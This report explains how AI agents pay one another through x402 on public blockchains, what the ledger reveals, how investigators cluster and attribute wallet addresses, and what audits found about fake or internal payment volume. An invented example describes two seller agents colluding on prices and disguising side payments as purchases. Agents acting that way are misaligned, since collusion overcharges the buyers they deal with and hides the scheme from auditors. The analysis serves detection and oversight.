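# Public ledgers as an audit trail for payments among AI agents, and their effect on collusion

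## How AI agents pay one another and what the ledger records

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task for a person or a firm, often over many steps and without anyone approving each one. Some steps cost money. For example, an agent that writes a market report may need a search engine and a price database, and each may be sold by another program that charges per request. Since 2025, several companies have published standards that let agents make such payments themselves. The most widely used, x402, settles payments on public blockchains, where anyone can look them up.

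AI agents pay one another over blockchains mostly to avoid card fees. Stripe charges American merchants 2.9% plus 30 cents for a standard online card payment, and card settlement commonly takes one to three business days, according to *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The fixed fee alone would be thirty times the price of a one-cent purchase. Stripe accordingly sets a minimum of $0.50 for an agent's card payment and $0.01 for a payment in digital tokens, according to its *Machine payments* documentation.

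### Ledgers, tokens and addresses

A public ledger is a record of transfers that many computers keep jointly, that anyone can read and that no single party can rewrite. The relevant ledgers are blockchains, named for the blocks, or batches, in which the computers add new transfers. Most of the evidence on agent payments comes from Base, a blockchain that the American crypto exchange Coinbase started, and some comes from another blockchain, Solana.

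A token is a unit of value that exists as a balance on such a ledger. A stablecoin is a token meant to hold the value of an ordinary currency, usually the dollar. Agents overwhelmingly use a stablecoin called USDC. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain-tracing firm TRM Labs, found that USDC made up 99.6% of the value it could attribute to x402. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that moves tokens when stated conditions hold. USDC is itself a smart contract that keeps a table of who holds how much and updates it when it receives a valid signed instruction.

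The ledger is pseudonymous, meaning that every transfer is visible but the parties appear only as addresses, not names. An address is a string of characters that sends or receives tokens, and whoever has the matching secret key can sign transfers from it. Creating an address is free and needs nobody's permission, so a single firm can have ten thousand. An address's operator is the person or firm that controls both the address and the agents that use it.

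### One payment, step by step

Suppose an agent wants to run one query on a paid web-search service, at a price of one cent.

The agent first sends an ordinary web request with no payment attached. The seller's server answers with status code 402, "Payment Required", which went unused on the web until x402 adopted it. The server also sends the payment terms. Under the x402 specification, these include the web address of the resource, the amount, the token, the network, the seller's address on that network and a time limit, which is 60 seconds in the specification's example. The amount in that example is 10000, which equals one cent because USDC has six decimal places.

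The agent now accepts or declines. The protocol doesn't set spending limits, so whoever builds the agent must put any limit in the software around it. If the agent accepts, it signs an authorization that contains the payer's address, the payee's address, the amount, the earliest and latest times it is valid, and a random number (the nonce) that stops anyone from using the authorization twice. Under the fixed-price scheme that x402's *Exact* page describes, the agent signs for exactly the advertised amount. It then sends its request again with the signed authorization attached.

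The server can check the authorization and submit it to the blockchain itself, but it usually leaves both jobs to a facilitator, a service that is optional and never holds the funds, according to Cloudflare's developer documentation. The facilitator checks that the signature is genuine and that the payer has enough USDC. It also checks the amount, payee and times against the seller's terms, and does a trial run of the transfer. In the sequence Coinbase documents for its own facilitator, the server then performs the search before asking the facilitator to collect the money.

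To collect the payment, the facilitator submits the authorization to the USDC contract in its own transaction and pays the network fee, known as gas. The contract settles the payment by moving 10,000 units (one cent) from the agent's address to the seller's, and logs the authorization as used. The facilitator cannot divert the money because the seller's address is part of what the agent signed, a property that x402's *Exact Scheme* document emphasizes. The server then returns the search results and a receipt with the transaction's identifier on the ledger.

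Sponsoring the fee is cheap. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 136.7 million x402 settlements on Base between September 2025 and June 2026 and put their total gas cost at about $355,583, or roughly a quarter of a cent per settlement.

### What the ledger holds and what it leaves out

For the one-cent search, anyone with a web browser could afterwards find the following.

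| Field | In the example |
|---|---|
| Payer's address | The agent's address, which signed the authorization |
| Payee's address | The address that the seller gave in its 402 reply |
| Amount | 10,000 units of USDC, or $0.01 |
| Time | The time of the block that contains the transfer |
| Relaying address | The facilitator's address, which submitted the transaction and paid the gas |
| Nonce | The random number from the authorization |

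The ledger records the facilitator's relaying address as the sender of the transaction, although the money never belonged to the facilitator. Anyone who assumed the sender was the payer would conclude that about thirty facilitators did all the buying. Ling and colleagues instead identify the payer from the signed authorization.

The record also doesn't mark the transfer as an x402 payment. The 402 reply happened on the web, and the USDC contract logs the same event for any transfer that uses this kind of signed authorization. Ling and colleagues and Jin and colleagues therefore identify x402 payments by checking the relaying address against public lists of known facilitators, using 30 and 21 facilitators respectively. Both counts would miss an unlisted facilitator.

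For an auditor, the worst gap is probably that the ledger doesn't record what the agent bought. A description of the purchase accompanies the payment, but only over the web. Agentic AI Foundation's *402 Payment Required* shows a decoded exchange for a tool that counts word frequencies at $0.0011 a call (the signature is real, but the final transfer is simulated). The tool's web address appears in both the seller's terms and the agent's reply, but it is outside the payment authorization, which is the only part that goes to the ledger.

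An auditor can sometimes guess what an agent bought by looking up the payee address in the Bazaar, Coinbase's public catalogue, where sellers list their resources with a price and a payee address. But in June 2026 Ling and colleagues found that 25,163 listings on Base shared only 811 payee addresses, an average of about 31 listings per address. Matching a payment to a listed address can therefore leave many things the agent might have bought.

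The ledger also doesn't record whether the service was delivered. A server that took the one-cent payment and sent back an error page would leave the same entries as one that sent good search results.

The ledger records only the prices that buyers accepted. It omits quotes that buyers refused and sellers whom nobody paid, which is a real loss for anyone studying price-fixing. An auditor can recover some of the missing prices by requesting quotes, since a seller's server sends its 402 reply before any money changes hands. Ling and colleagues tried this on the 910 web hosts in the catalogue and got a live demand for payment from 474 of them. However, the x402 specification allows sellers to give discounts to buyers who identify themselves, and an auditor who asks anonymously learns only the price offered to unidentified buyers.

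The ledger does not show who controls the paying and receiving addresses, or whether one operator controls both. Agents can register an identity on a blockchain under a standard called EIP-8004. Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 registrations by August 2026, but registration is voluntary, and Hodge reports that most participants do not use it.

The ledger also doesn't show whether the payer is an AI. A scheduled script can go through the same 402 exchange and leave an identical record. Hodge tried to bound the agents' share with a loose test and a strict one. The loose test required small payments of varying size. The strict test also required activity over several months, plus either a registration or payments to more than one seller. After removing traffic that did not look like commerce, Hodge put the agents' share of the remaining $25.6 million at between 0.6% and 7.5%. Hodge acknowledges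 that this range depends on a judgement call to treat as a script any agent that keeps paying one service the same price.

The buyer and the seller each have the web messages and can use the nonce and the transaction identifier to match a message to its entry on the ledger. An authority that could compel a seller to hand over its server logs could do the same. An outsider without those logs has only the six fields in the table and whatever it can infer.

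### The other standards, as of late 2026

x402 launched in May 2025. Version 2 followed in December of that year, and InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) reported in August 2026 that the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software projects, now hosts it. Three other standards have serious backing, and they leave outsiders less to read.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets a merchant verify that a user authorized an agent's purchase. Google created it and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body (*We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). AP2 handles authorization but does not move the money, so whether a public record exists depends on the payment method used.

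The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), from OpenAI and Stripe, connects an assistant such as ChatGPT to a shop's checkout. According to the ACP website, the money goes through the merchant's payment processor. Ordinary processors keep their records private.

MPP, the Machine Payments Protocol, comes from Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo. It uses the same 402 exchange as x402 but accepts several kinds of money. MPP's *Frequently asked questions* page lists stablecoins, cards and Bitcoin's Lightning network as in production. Card payments leave no public record. For stablecoins, the public record depends on which of the two modes on MPP's *Tempo* page is used. A "charge" puts one transaction on Tempo's ledger for each request. In a "session", which the page recommends, the buyer signs vouchers privately and the seller periodically settles the total.

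An MPP charge leaves a better record than an x402 settlement in one respect, because the buyer's software must attach a memo that ties the transfer to a specific 402 reply. Tempo's *Attach a Transfer Memo* guide says a memo is 32 bytes. A reference of that length lets the seller match the payment to its own files, but it hardly tells the public what was bought.

Hodge calls x402 the only one of the four standards whose full volume is visible on-chain. This is now slightly overstated, because x402 sellers can also defer settlement and collect for a batch of payments at once, according to Coinbase's documentation, and the ledger does not list the individual payments in a batch. x402 is still probably the best case an auditor will get.

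The sums are still tiny. In the 30 days to early August 2026, Jin and colleagues counted 11.64 million x402 settlements on Base, worth a total of $639,049, or about five and a half cents each. The payments came from 16,892 buyers and went to 84,314 sellers. Having about five sellers for every buyer is unusual for a market, and much of the traffic on x402 is not trade between independent parties.

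### Two sellers and one record

Collusion occurs when parties who should compete or act independently coordinate in ways that harm others. An invented example shows the forms it could take among agents.

Two seller agents, A and B, offer the same web search. Each query costs the seller 0.2 cents to serve. Buyers want 10,000 queries a day, go to whichever seller is cheaper, and split evenly if the prices match. Competition would push the price down towards 0.2 cents. If both sellers charge one cent instead, they make a profit of $80 a day, $40 each, and buyers pay five times as much as they would at 0.2 cents.

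The one-cent price is not automatically stable, because A can cut its price to 0.9 cents, take every customer and make $70 that day. B can respond the next day by dropping its price to cost, and then neither makes anything. A may keep its price up only because it expects that response. Collusion is tacit when the sellers keep the price high only because each expects retaliation, without any agreement or messages. If A and B (or their operators) had agreed on one cent in a chat, it would be collusion by agreement. The customers' payments would look the same on the ledger in both cases.

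The sellers could instead give A all the business. B quotes two cents and gets no customers, A serves all 10,000 queries and makes the full $80, and A then sends B $40 for not competing. That $40 is a side payment, a transfer between colluders that shares the gains or compensates a member for holding back. A can disguise it by "buying" 4,000 one-cent searches that B need not run, and the ledger will then contain 4,000 entries in the same form as any customer's.

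At least two groups may be interested in these entries. The first is auditors, meaning any outsiders who read the ledger to find misconduct, whether authorities, researchers or cheated customers. The second is the colluders, who need to know whether their partners are keeping to the arrangement. Economists have long treated the difficulty of checking this as a central weakness of cartels. This report calls the colluders' observation of one another partner monitoring.

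If A quietly cuts its price to 0.9 cents, payments of 9,000 units start to arrive at its address within seconds. Anyone can get that address by asking A's server for a quote, so B can watch the payments come in. They give B proof of a breach, and it can retaliate the same day. An auditor looking at the same entries sees a seller lowering its price, as sellers do when they compete.

A public ledger might make collusion harder to sustain, because any auditor can find side payments and suspiciously steady prices on it. It might also make collusion easier, because colluders can quickly and reliably detect when one of them breaks the agreement. Colluders have an advantage over auditors because they already know who owns each address and what each payment was for, which an auditor has to infer.

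## Tracing wallet addresses to the people or firms behind them

An auditor who sees seller A pay seller B $40 needs to know whether A and B are rivals. If one firm owns both, the $40 is an internal transfer, and the same firm sets their matching prices.

Investigators usually first group addresses that appear to have one operator (clustering), then try to identify that operator (attribution). If they wrongly group two rivals' addresses together, a side payment between the rivals looks like an internal transfer, and the collusion goes unnoticed. An ordinary business can also look like a cartel if investigators fail to link two shops with the same owner.

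### Two rules from Bitcoin

The standard clustering rules come from Bitcoin, the oldest public blockchain, and depend on how people spend bitcoins. Each payment received at an address stays a separate lump instead of being added to a running balance, and the owner has to spend each lump whole. Suppose Alice has received 3 bitcoins at one address and 4 at another, and wants to pay Bob 6. Her software combines both lumps in one transaction, sends 6 to Bob and returns 1 to a new address it creates for Alice.

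Meiklejohn, Pomarole and colleagues (2013), in *A Fistful of Bitcoins*, grouped addresses with two rules. The co-spending rule, which earlier researchers had also used, assigns all the addresses that pay into one transaction to the same controller, because the sender needs the secret key for each. If one transaction spends from addresses A and B, and another from B and C, the rule groups all three together. This rule alone reduced about 12 million addresses to at most 6.6 million users.

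The change rule links Alice's new address to her. Wallet software tends to create a new address for change and never use it again, so if exactly one receiving address has never appeared before, the rule assigns it to the payer. If Bob's address were also new, the rule would not apply.

The change rule is riskier because it depends on the habits of wallet software. To estimate its errors, Meiklejohn and colleagues replayed Bitcoin's history and checked whether the supposed one-time addresses received money again. About 13% did. Most of these were harmless, because dice-gambling sites send winnings back to the address that placed the bet. Excluding those cases cut the estimated error rate to 1%, and waiting a week before labelling an address cut it to 0.17%.

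Even with an error rate of only 0.17% per link, the researchers got a single cluster of 1.6 million addresses that wrongly combined the exchange Mt. Gox, the payment processor BitPay and the drug market Silk Road. One false link between two large clusters merges everything in both, so a low error rate per link is weak evidence that the clusters are accurate. The researchers had to exclude two more patterns of address reuse and remove some other false links by hand.

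*Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (Möser and Narayanan, 2021) reports a much larger test, which scored 26 rules for spotting change addresses. The test used 35.26 million transactions in which the payer had later revealed the change address by spending from it together with an older address. Most of the rules made few false identifications but found only 10% to 30% of the change addresses. A machine-learning model that combined the clues found about twice as many as a majority vote of the rules, at low rates of false identification. But when Möser and Narayanan used the model to cluster the rest of Bitcoin, it again grouped unrelated owners into giant clusters until they restricted which clusters could merge.

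The answer key isn't perfect either, because it relies on the co-spending rule, which some users deliberately defeat. In a CoinJoin, for example, strangers combine their payments in one transaction, so the rule wrongly groups them as one person. Möser and Narayanan filtered out the CoinJoins they could detect, but say some errors may remain.

### Rules for ledgers that keep balances

Base and Solana keep a balance for each address, as a bank does for each account. An x402 payer with $50 can send one cent and leave the other $49.99 at the same address. Payers don't have to combine funds from several addresses or receive change, so neither Bitcoin rule works, and auditors have to use other clues.

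A common funder is one clue that wallets belong to the same operator. A new address is empty, so someone has to send it money. On many blockchains it also needs some of the network's own currency to pay fees, and whoever supplies that currency leaves a trace. An x402 payer doesn't need it because the facilitator pays the fees, so an auditor has to trace the USDC instead. Ling and colleagues merge wallets with the same funder only if that funder sends money almost exclusively to one operator's wallets and the seller they pay. Without this condition, everyone who had withdrawn from the same exchange wallet would end up in one cluster.

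Identical seed amounts are further evidence that wallets are linked. If one funder sends exactly $50 to each of several hundred wallets, a single program probably set them all up, but the amounts don't show on whose behalf it ran.

Wallet addresses can also be linked through the deposit addresses that exchanges give their customers. *Tutela* (2022), a paper on a privacy tool for the Ethereum blockchain, explains that an exchange typically creates one deposit address per customer and forwards whatever arrives there to its main wallet. Two addresses that send money to the same deposit address therefore probably have the same owner. Exchanges don't publish deposit addresses, so the tool looks for an address that receives a payment and soon afterwards forwards nearly the same amount to a known exchange wallet. The user has to choose how large a difference in amount and time to allow.

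In a collusion case, this rule could wrongly merge two rivals into one owner. This will happen if seller A sends its side payment straight to seller B's deposit address and B also deposits its own earnings there.

The last clue is a pattern in the addresses. Addresses on Base are effectively random strings of hexadecimal digits, but an operator can keep generating keys until it gets an address with a chosen ending. The chance that a random address has a given six-digit ending is 1 in 16⁶, or about 1 in 16.8 million, so a batch of wallets with the same ending is unlikely to be a coincidence. Another operator might have copied the ending, though, since a computer can generate 16.8 million keys quickly.

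Ling and colleagues clustered x402 wallets into operators by common funder and by patterned addresses. It took the 112 busiest paying wallets on Base to account for more than half of all settlements, but only three operators after clustering. Unlike the Bitcoin researchers, they had no record of who owned the wallets to test the merges against, so the error rate is unknown.

### From a cluster to a legal person

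An auditor can often label a cluster by doing business with its owner. Meiklejohn and colleagues opened accounts, gambled and bought goods in 344 transactions, and noted which addresses the other party used. This gave them 1,070 labelled addresses, and clustering extended the labels to more than 1.8 million.

Labelling sellers is even easier with x402, because a seller's server gives its payee address to anyone who requests a quote. The auditor can then match the address to a web domain. The domain alone doesn't identify a legal person, but its registrar and hosting company may know who pays for it.

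Buyers don't advertise, so an auditor usually has to follow their money to a business that knows its customers. Most people who convert USDC to dollars use an exchange, and exchanges in most large economies must verify their customers' identities. Circle, which issues USDC, also verifies the firms that buy or redeem tokens with it directly, although most holders get their tokens elsewhere. If a cluster of addresses got its first money from an exchange, or sends its earnings to one, the exchange can match the transfer to an account. Coinbase is an obvious exchange to ask, since its facilitator relayed 64% of the x402 settlements that Ling and colleagues counted on Base.

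Police and prosecutors can use a subpoena or court order to make exchanges hand over these records, and competition authorities have their own powers to demand documents. A cheated customer who sues may persuade a court to order disclosure. Researchers and journalists can't compel it. Meiklejohn and colleagues concluded in 2013 that an agency with subpoena power would be well placed to identify who was paying whom. That still seems right, but an exchange abroad may not cooperate, and the account may be in a shell company's name.

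Leaks can also connect names to addresses. In 2022, documents from the bankruptcy of the crypto platform Celsius revealed customers' names alongside the date, token and exact amount of their transfers, with the addresses blacked out. *Pseudonymity at Risk* (Smirnov, Schmid and Victor, 2026) simulated such a leak on Ethereum and found that the day, token and exact amount could be enough to identify over 85% of depositors. Unusual amounts are the easiest to match, so a top-up of $1,283.17 would probably be easier to trace than a one-cent payment, which would look the same as thousands of others.

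Many investigators buy address attributions from specialist firms. *Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025) tested the market leader, Chainalysis, against data from three illegal services that the authorities had seized. Fewer than 0.5% of its results were false positives, but its accuracy ranged from about 25% to 95%, and the researchers treat its results as a lower bound. If this holds more widely, addresses that share a label probably belong together, but addresses without a common label may still have one owner. The sample was small, and none of the three services sold to AI agents.

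Clustering alone is a weak basis for an accusation. *Improved Bitcoin simulation model and address heuristic method* (2025) describes clustering as guidance for investigators, who normally add evidence from outside the ledger.

### Forty wallets with $50 each

Suppose an address, F, sends $50 of USDC to each of 40 new wallets one morning. Over the next month, the wallets spend the whole $2,000 in 200,000 one-cent payments. F might belong to a seller that is inventing customers to look popular, or to a wallet provider that holds money for 40 clients and gives each client's agent the same starting balance. Ling and colleagues point out that both arrangements produce the same funding pattern. On Base, they found one funder that had seeded 337 wallets with either $50 or $40 each.

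A common funder and equal amounts barely help an auditor tell fake customers from real ones. By Bayes' rule, the auditor should multiply the initial odds that the customers are fake by the probability of the evidence if they are fake, divided by its probability if they are real. For this funding pattern, that ratio is close to 1, so an auditor who started at even odds should stay at about even odds.

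Clustering correctly assigns the 40 wallets to one controller under either explanation. Meiklejohn and colleagues distinguish between controlling an address and owning the money in it, and a wallet provider controls many addresses that contain other people's money. The auditor still needs to know whether the controller holds these wallets for 40 customers, and the later payments can help.

| Evidence | Suggests fake customers | Suggests real clients |
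|---|---|---|
| Where the wallets spend | All 40 pay the same seller | They pay various sellers, in different mixes |
| What the seller does with its income | Sends nearly all of it back to F | Keeps it or spends it elsewhere |
| Where F gets its money | From that seller | From many unrelated addresses |
| Timing | Wallets start together and pay at fixed intervals | Wallets start, pause and stop at different times |
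| Top-ups | Equal amounts on the same day | Amounts that follow each client's spending |

Ling and colleagues give the most weight to whether money returns to whoever funded the payer. An x402 payment doesn't do this itself, so returning the money requires a separate, deliberate transfer. If the seller receives $2,000 from 200,000 sales and sends $1,960 back to the funder, at most $40 has left the group. Ling and colleagues treat perfectly regular timing as weaker evidence, because a real agent may also run on a schedule.

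Even the return of the money doesn't prove that the customers are fake. A wallet provider might run its own gateway through which its clients' agents buy outside services. The gateway could collect the agents' one-cent payments, send the USDC back to the provider's main wallet, and pay the outside services by card. The ledger would show the same loop of payments as it would with fake customers.

The 337-wallet case could conceivably be of this kind. About 98% of what the seller received went straight back to the funder, which looks suspicious. But Ling and colleagues also cite the operator's product page to document how legitimate wallet providers fund their clients' agents, and they do not say whether the operator has real business off the ledger.

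Client contracts, invoices, server logs and bank deposits from 40 separate customers would show who is behind the cluster of wallets. An authority can demand these records, but a researcher can't and should probably leave such a cluster unresolved.

### Agents that register themselves

Auditors would have to infer less if agents identified themselves. ERC-8004, a voluntary standard for registering agents, defines three registries for each blockchain.

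The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token, which its owner can transfer. The token links to a file, usually stored outside the registry, with the agent's name, description and services. The registry also lists a payment address. This is the owner's address by default, and changing it requires a signature from the new address. A registration can therefore show that an agent's owner controls a payment address, but nobody checks who the owner is.

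The reputation registry lets any address score an agent, except the addresses of the agent's registered owner and authorized operators. Reviewers can attach proof of payment but don't have to. Independent checkers can record in the validation registry whether an agent did its work properly.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every identity and reputation entry on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from the standard's launch in early 2026 to 13 May. They found no working validation registry on any of the three.

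| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Share of reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Only about 7% of the 173,473 registrations came with a valid file that declared at least one service, and a declared service may not work. On Ethereum, 53% of registrations had no link to a file. The address that first receives a registration may not belong to the agent's operator. For example, an account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 registrations on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses.

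The reputation scores are worse. To find single parties posing as many reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's first funds and flagged groups with a common source. They describe leaving out smart contracts as funders but do not mention leaving out exchanges. If exchange wallets stayed in, the method would have flagged strangers who merely bought their first tokens at the same exchange, which is the usual weakness of the common-funder rule. In that case, the percentages in the table may well be too high.

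There is better evidence that people fake reviews on a large scale. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 of the 29,444 feedback records. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of those wallets never transacted again. Shared use of an exchange would not explain either pattern. The median cost of faking a review on Base was only $0.0027, and one top score was enough to lift the median agent's average to 90 out of 100.

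Xiong and colleagues couldn't reliably match payments to agents, so they couldn't check whether each reviewer had paid the agent under review. A payment sent directly to an agent's wallet identifies the agent only if no other agent lists the same wallet at that time, and many agents share one. They instead checked whether each reviewer on Base had ever made the kind of USDC transfer that x402 uses. Of these reviewers, 93.8% had not, so they had not bought anything through x402 with the address they reviewed from.

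Payments through escrow, where a contract holds the money until the work is done, are harder still to match. Of the 669 feedback records on Base that cited an x402 payment, 668 cited a deposit into a single escrow contract, which belongs to the Agent Commerce Protocol from Virtuals (not the OpenAI and Stripe standard with the same initials). The deposit carries no job number. The contract later pays the provider, but in this data the receiving address never matched a wallet that any agent had declared. For these payments, an auditor can rely only on the reviewer's claim about which agent the money was meant for.

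## What an audit of 137 million agent payments could and could not prove

The fullest audit of agent payments so far is by Ling and colleagues, who examined every x402 settlement they could identify on Base from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. They found 136,708,672 settlements worth $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents each, and tried to work out how much of this was trade between independent parties. In 85% of the settlements, the payer and payee were the same wallet or belonged to the same group of linked wallets.

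The audit is strong evidence that most x402 traffic is not independent trade. It is much weaker evidence about collusion, because its method detects operators who pay themselves, not colluders, who pay one another.

### Which transfers to count

The ledger doesn't label x402 payments, so the total depends on the rule used to identify them. Ling and colleagues compared three rules over the same 280 days.

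| Rule | Total value | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| All USDC transfers sent by any address that ever relayed a signed authorization | $42.3 billion | Includes treasury transfers and crypto trades |
| All USDC transfers made with a signed authorization | $772.1 million | Includes authorized transfers unrelated to x402 |
| Transfers made with a signed authorization and relayed by a listed x402 facilitator | $44.1 million | Misses facilitators that are not on the lists |

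The $772 million rule and the $44 million rule include nearly the same number of transfers, 140.3 million and 136.7 million. But the 3.6 million transfers that only the looser rule includes average about $204 each and account for 94% of its total value.

The researchers used the strictest rule. They combined two lists of facilitators, one from the data firm Allium and one from the website x402scan. Of the 30 facilitators, 29 were on both lists, and the other, listed only by Allium, handled about 0.01% of the settlements. The choice of list therefore hardly matters, unless a large facilitator is missing from both.

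Solana's ledger has no mark for signed authorizations, so on Solana the researchers counted every USDC transfer for which a listed facilitator paid the fee. They treat the total, 49.5 million settlements worth $9.0 million, as an upper limit and exclude it from their main results.

### When honest buyers are machines too

Wash trading means trading or paying between addresses that one party controls to fake real activity. Investigators learned to spot it on crypto exchanges and in markets for digital collectibles, where scripts stand out among human customers. Scripts trade day and night at fixed intervals, in round or identical amounts and at high volume, often from wallets funded by the same source.

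An honest agent could produce the same ledger entries as a wash trader's script. Suppose a shipping firm's agent checks a weather service every ten seconds, day and night, at $0.001 a call. It makes 8,640 identical payments a day, and its wallet provider may have funded its wallet from the same account as hundreds of other clients' wallets. Detectors built for exchanges also rely on bids, offers and the gaps between them, which x402 payments don't have.

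Ling and colleagues therefore checked whether the money ever reaches anyone outside the payer's own group, a test that does not depend on how the payer behaves. Paying on a schedule or at a fixed price doesn't send a seller's income back to whoever funded its customers, so the test doesn't flag a buyer merely for being automated.

The researchers built a graph with a point for each address and an arrow for each USDC transfer. It covered three kinds of transfer: payments from buyers to sellers, earlier transfers that funded the buyers, and later transfers of the sellers' income. Starting from the busiest sellers, they traced each buyer's funder and grouped linked wallets into clusters, leaving out exchanges, bridges and facilitators. They then checked whether each payment ended inside the payer's cluster.

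### Fictitious, internal and unattributed payments

The researchers sorted the settlements into three tiers. A settlement is fictitious if an address pays itself, or if the payment is within a cluster that no money ever leaves. It is internal if the payer and payee are in the same cluster but some money leaves that cluster. All other settlements are unattributed, either because the payee is outside the payer's cluster or because the researchers couldn't place the payer in any cluster.

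| Tier | Share of settlements | Value | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | 21.20% | $23.9 million | 54.08% |
| Internal | 63.78% | $7.4 million | 16.82% |
| Unattributed | 15.02% | $12.8 million | 29.09% |

Self-payments make up nearly all of the fictitious tier, and three wallets made 27.1 million of them in November 2025. A wallet that holds one dollar can pay itself that dollar a million times and add $1 million to the total, which helps explain why a fifth of the settlements account for more than half of the value. The three wallets got their first money from two exchanges, so a search for a common funder would not have linked them. But all three stopped within the same two seconds on 28 November, so one program probably ran them.

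The rest of the fictitious tier comes from four closed clusters. In each one, a funder put money into a set of wallets, and the wallets paid a single seller. The four sellers took in $779,489 in total and sent nothing outside their clusters.

Operators have a reason to do this, because x402scan ranks services by completed payments and the promoters of several crypto tokens point to x402 traffic. It costs them almost nothing while the facilitator pays the gas. When the largest facilitator began to charge for each settlement on 1 January 2026, the daily count dropped by about 684,000. The drop fits this explanation, but some of the largest groups of wallets were also winding down within days of that date, and Ling and colleagues don't try to separate the two causes.

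The number of buyers also fell, whereas in a growing market it would usually rise. In October 2025, 175,234 addresses made an average of 23 payments each. In December, only 46,791 addresses made payments, averaging 920 each.

The fictitious share is a conservative minimum, because a cluster counts as internal instead of fictitious if even one cent leaves it. Some internal clusters send a very small share of their payments outside. Four wallets connected to a service called ainalyst made 8.9 million payments inside their cluster and 1,139 outside it, or one outside payment for every 7,800 inside. In the cluster around another operator, t54, outsiders received 0.9% of the 29.5 million payments, and 70% of the paying wallets made their first payment on the same day.

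The fictitious and internal tiers together make up 85% of settlements, but the only evidence for some of the smaller internal clusters is a common funder. If all of those clusters turned out to contain independent parties, the combined share would fall to 72%, and most settlements would still be inside a linked group.

A linked group need not have a single controller, and the researchers don't claim that it does. They compare internal settlements to entries that a payment company makes in its own books, which nobody would count as sales by independent merchants. The comparison holds whether or not the company has real customers, so the 85% figure means that the payments can't be counted as independent sales, but it doesn't establish fraud.

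### The lnpay cluster, step by step

The largest internal cluster contains the 337 wallets that one funder seeded with $50 or $40 each. These wallets paid an address that lnpay, a payment gateway for agents, lists under its own web domain.

1. The funder put in $10,000 of USDC and used it to start filling the 337 wallets. Even at $40 each, filling them all takes $13,480, so some of the money must have come round again or arrived from elsewhere.
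2. The wallets paid one another. They received $1,261,430 through x402, and all but $314 of it came from other wallets in the same group.
3. The wallets made 31,551,433 payments to lnpay's address, worth $415,765 in total, or about 1.3 cents each. They paid no outside seller.
4. lnpay's address sent $408,848, or 98.34% of what it had received, back to the funder.

The remaining $6,917 left the cluster, which is the only reason these payments count as internal and not fictitious. Ling and colleagues treat that sum as the operator's net cost of producing 23% of all x402 settlements on Base. If the initial $10,000 was the only outside money, each dollar passed through lnpay's address about 42 times.

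The ledger proves that the money circulated and that the 31.6 million payments added up to more than the outside money that came in. It does not rule out that the wallets had real clients, because a gateway with real clients could also produce the loop in steps 3 and 4. The $1.26 million that the wallets paid one another is harder to explain this way, since a gateway's clients would normally buy from outside services.

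Timing doesn't settle the question either. Payments to lnpay arrived at almost the same rate at every hour of the day. A script would produce that pattern, but so would people paying from many time zones.

### How much of the trade is independent?

Ling and colleagues put the value of independent trade at between $187,861 and $20.3 million, a range of more than a hundredfold.

The upper figure counts everything outside the fictitious tier, or 46% of the total value, on the assumption that every internal payment had a real customer behind it. An auditor who rejects that assumption and counts only the unattributed tier gets $12.8 million.

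The lower figure is the part of the unattributed value that went to sellers in Coinbase's public catalogue. The other $12.6 million or so went to addresses outside it. Some of these may belong to private services that never advertised, and others may be ordinary wallets, including second wallets of the payer that the clustering rules failed to connect. They all look the same on the ledger, and collecting more months of transfers wouldn't distinguish them.

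The lower figure, $187,861, is not a strict bound because it could include payments from fake customers. A seller could fund these customers through an exchange, which would hide their common funder, and have them buy from its own catalogue listing. The researchers accept that finding no link between a payer and a seller doesn't prove they are unrelated. The figure is best read as the amount that identifiable services received from payers with no known connection to them.

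The researchers also tried to classify the unattributed payers by their behaviour. Seven people labelled a sample of 500 payers as independent, manufactured or unclear, using summaries of how each had paid. Models trained on those labels then flagged 88% of the 457,400 unattributed payers as manufactured. This estimate is weak evidence because both the people and the models relied on features such as payment size and frequency, which honest agents share with scripts. The researchers therefore leave it out of their bounds.

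Daily rhythm is somewhat more informative. Among payers of catalogued services with no known operator, activity varied strongly over the day, while most payers in the fictitious tier stayed active at a nearly constant rate. If an auditor picked one payer at random from each group, the payer from the catalogued group would have the stronger rhythm about 85% of the time. But this mostly separates payers whose activity follows human hours from those whose activity doesn't, so the shipping firm's weather agent would be wrongly grouped with the fictitious tier.

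Narrowing the range requires evidence from outside the ledger. A signed record that the seller delivered the service would help, especially if it came from a buyer with a verified identity.

### What the blockchain firms found

Published totals for agent payments differ widely. According to a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, Bloomberg reported $24 million for one 30-day period, while Allium's data showed about $3 million for the same period, and less after excluding wash trades. a16z crypto is a venture investor with an interest in the sector.

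Three firms that sell blockchain data or tracing tools have made their own counts. Hodge produced one for TRM Labs, and Bitquery produced another in *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026). The third comes from an October 2026 Chainalysis report, which Grigera Naón (2026) described for Fortune in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*.

| Source | What it counted | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
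| Ling and colleagues | Authorized transfers through listed facilitators on Base | September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million payments, $44.1 million |
| Hodge | Payments through known facilitators on Base, Solana and Polygon | May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million payments, $52.7 million |
| Bitquery | All authorized USDC transfers on five blockchains | August 2026 | 18.3 million payments, $2.59 billion |
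| Grigera Naón, on Chainalysis | x402 payments on Base | Mid-2025 to the third quarter of 2026 | Over 138 million payments |

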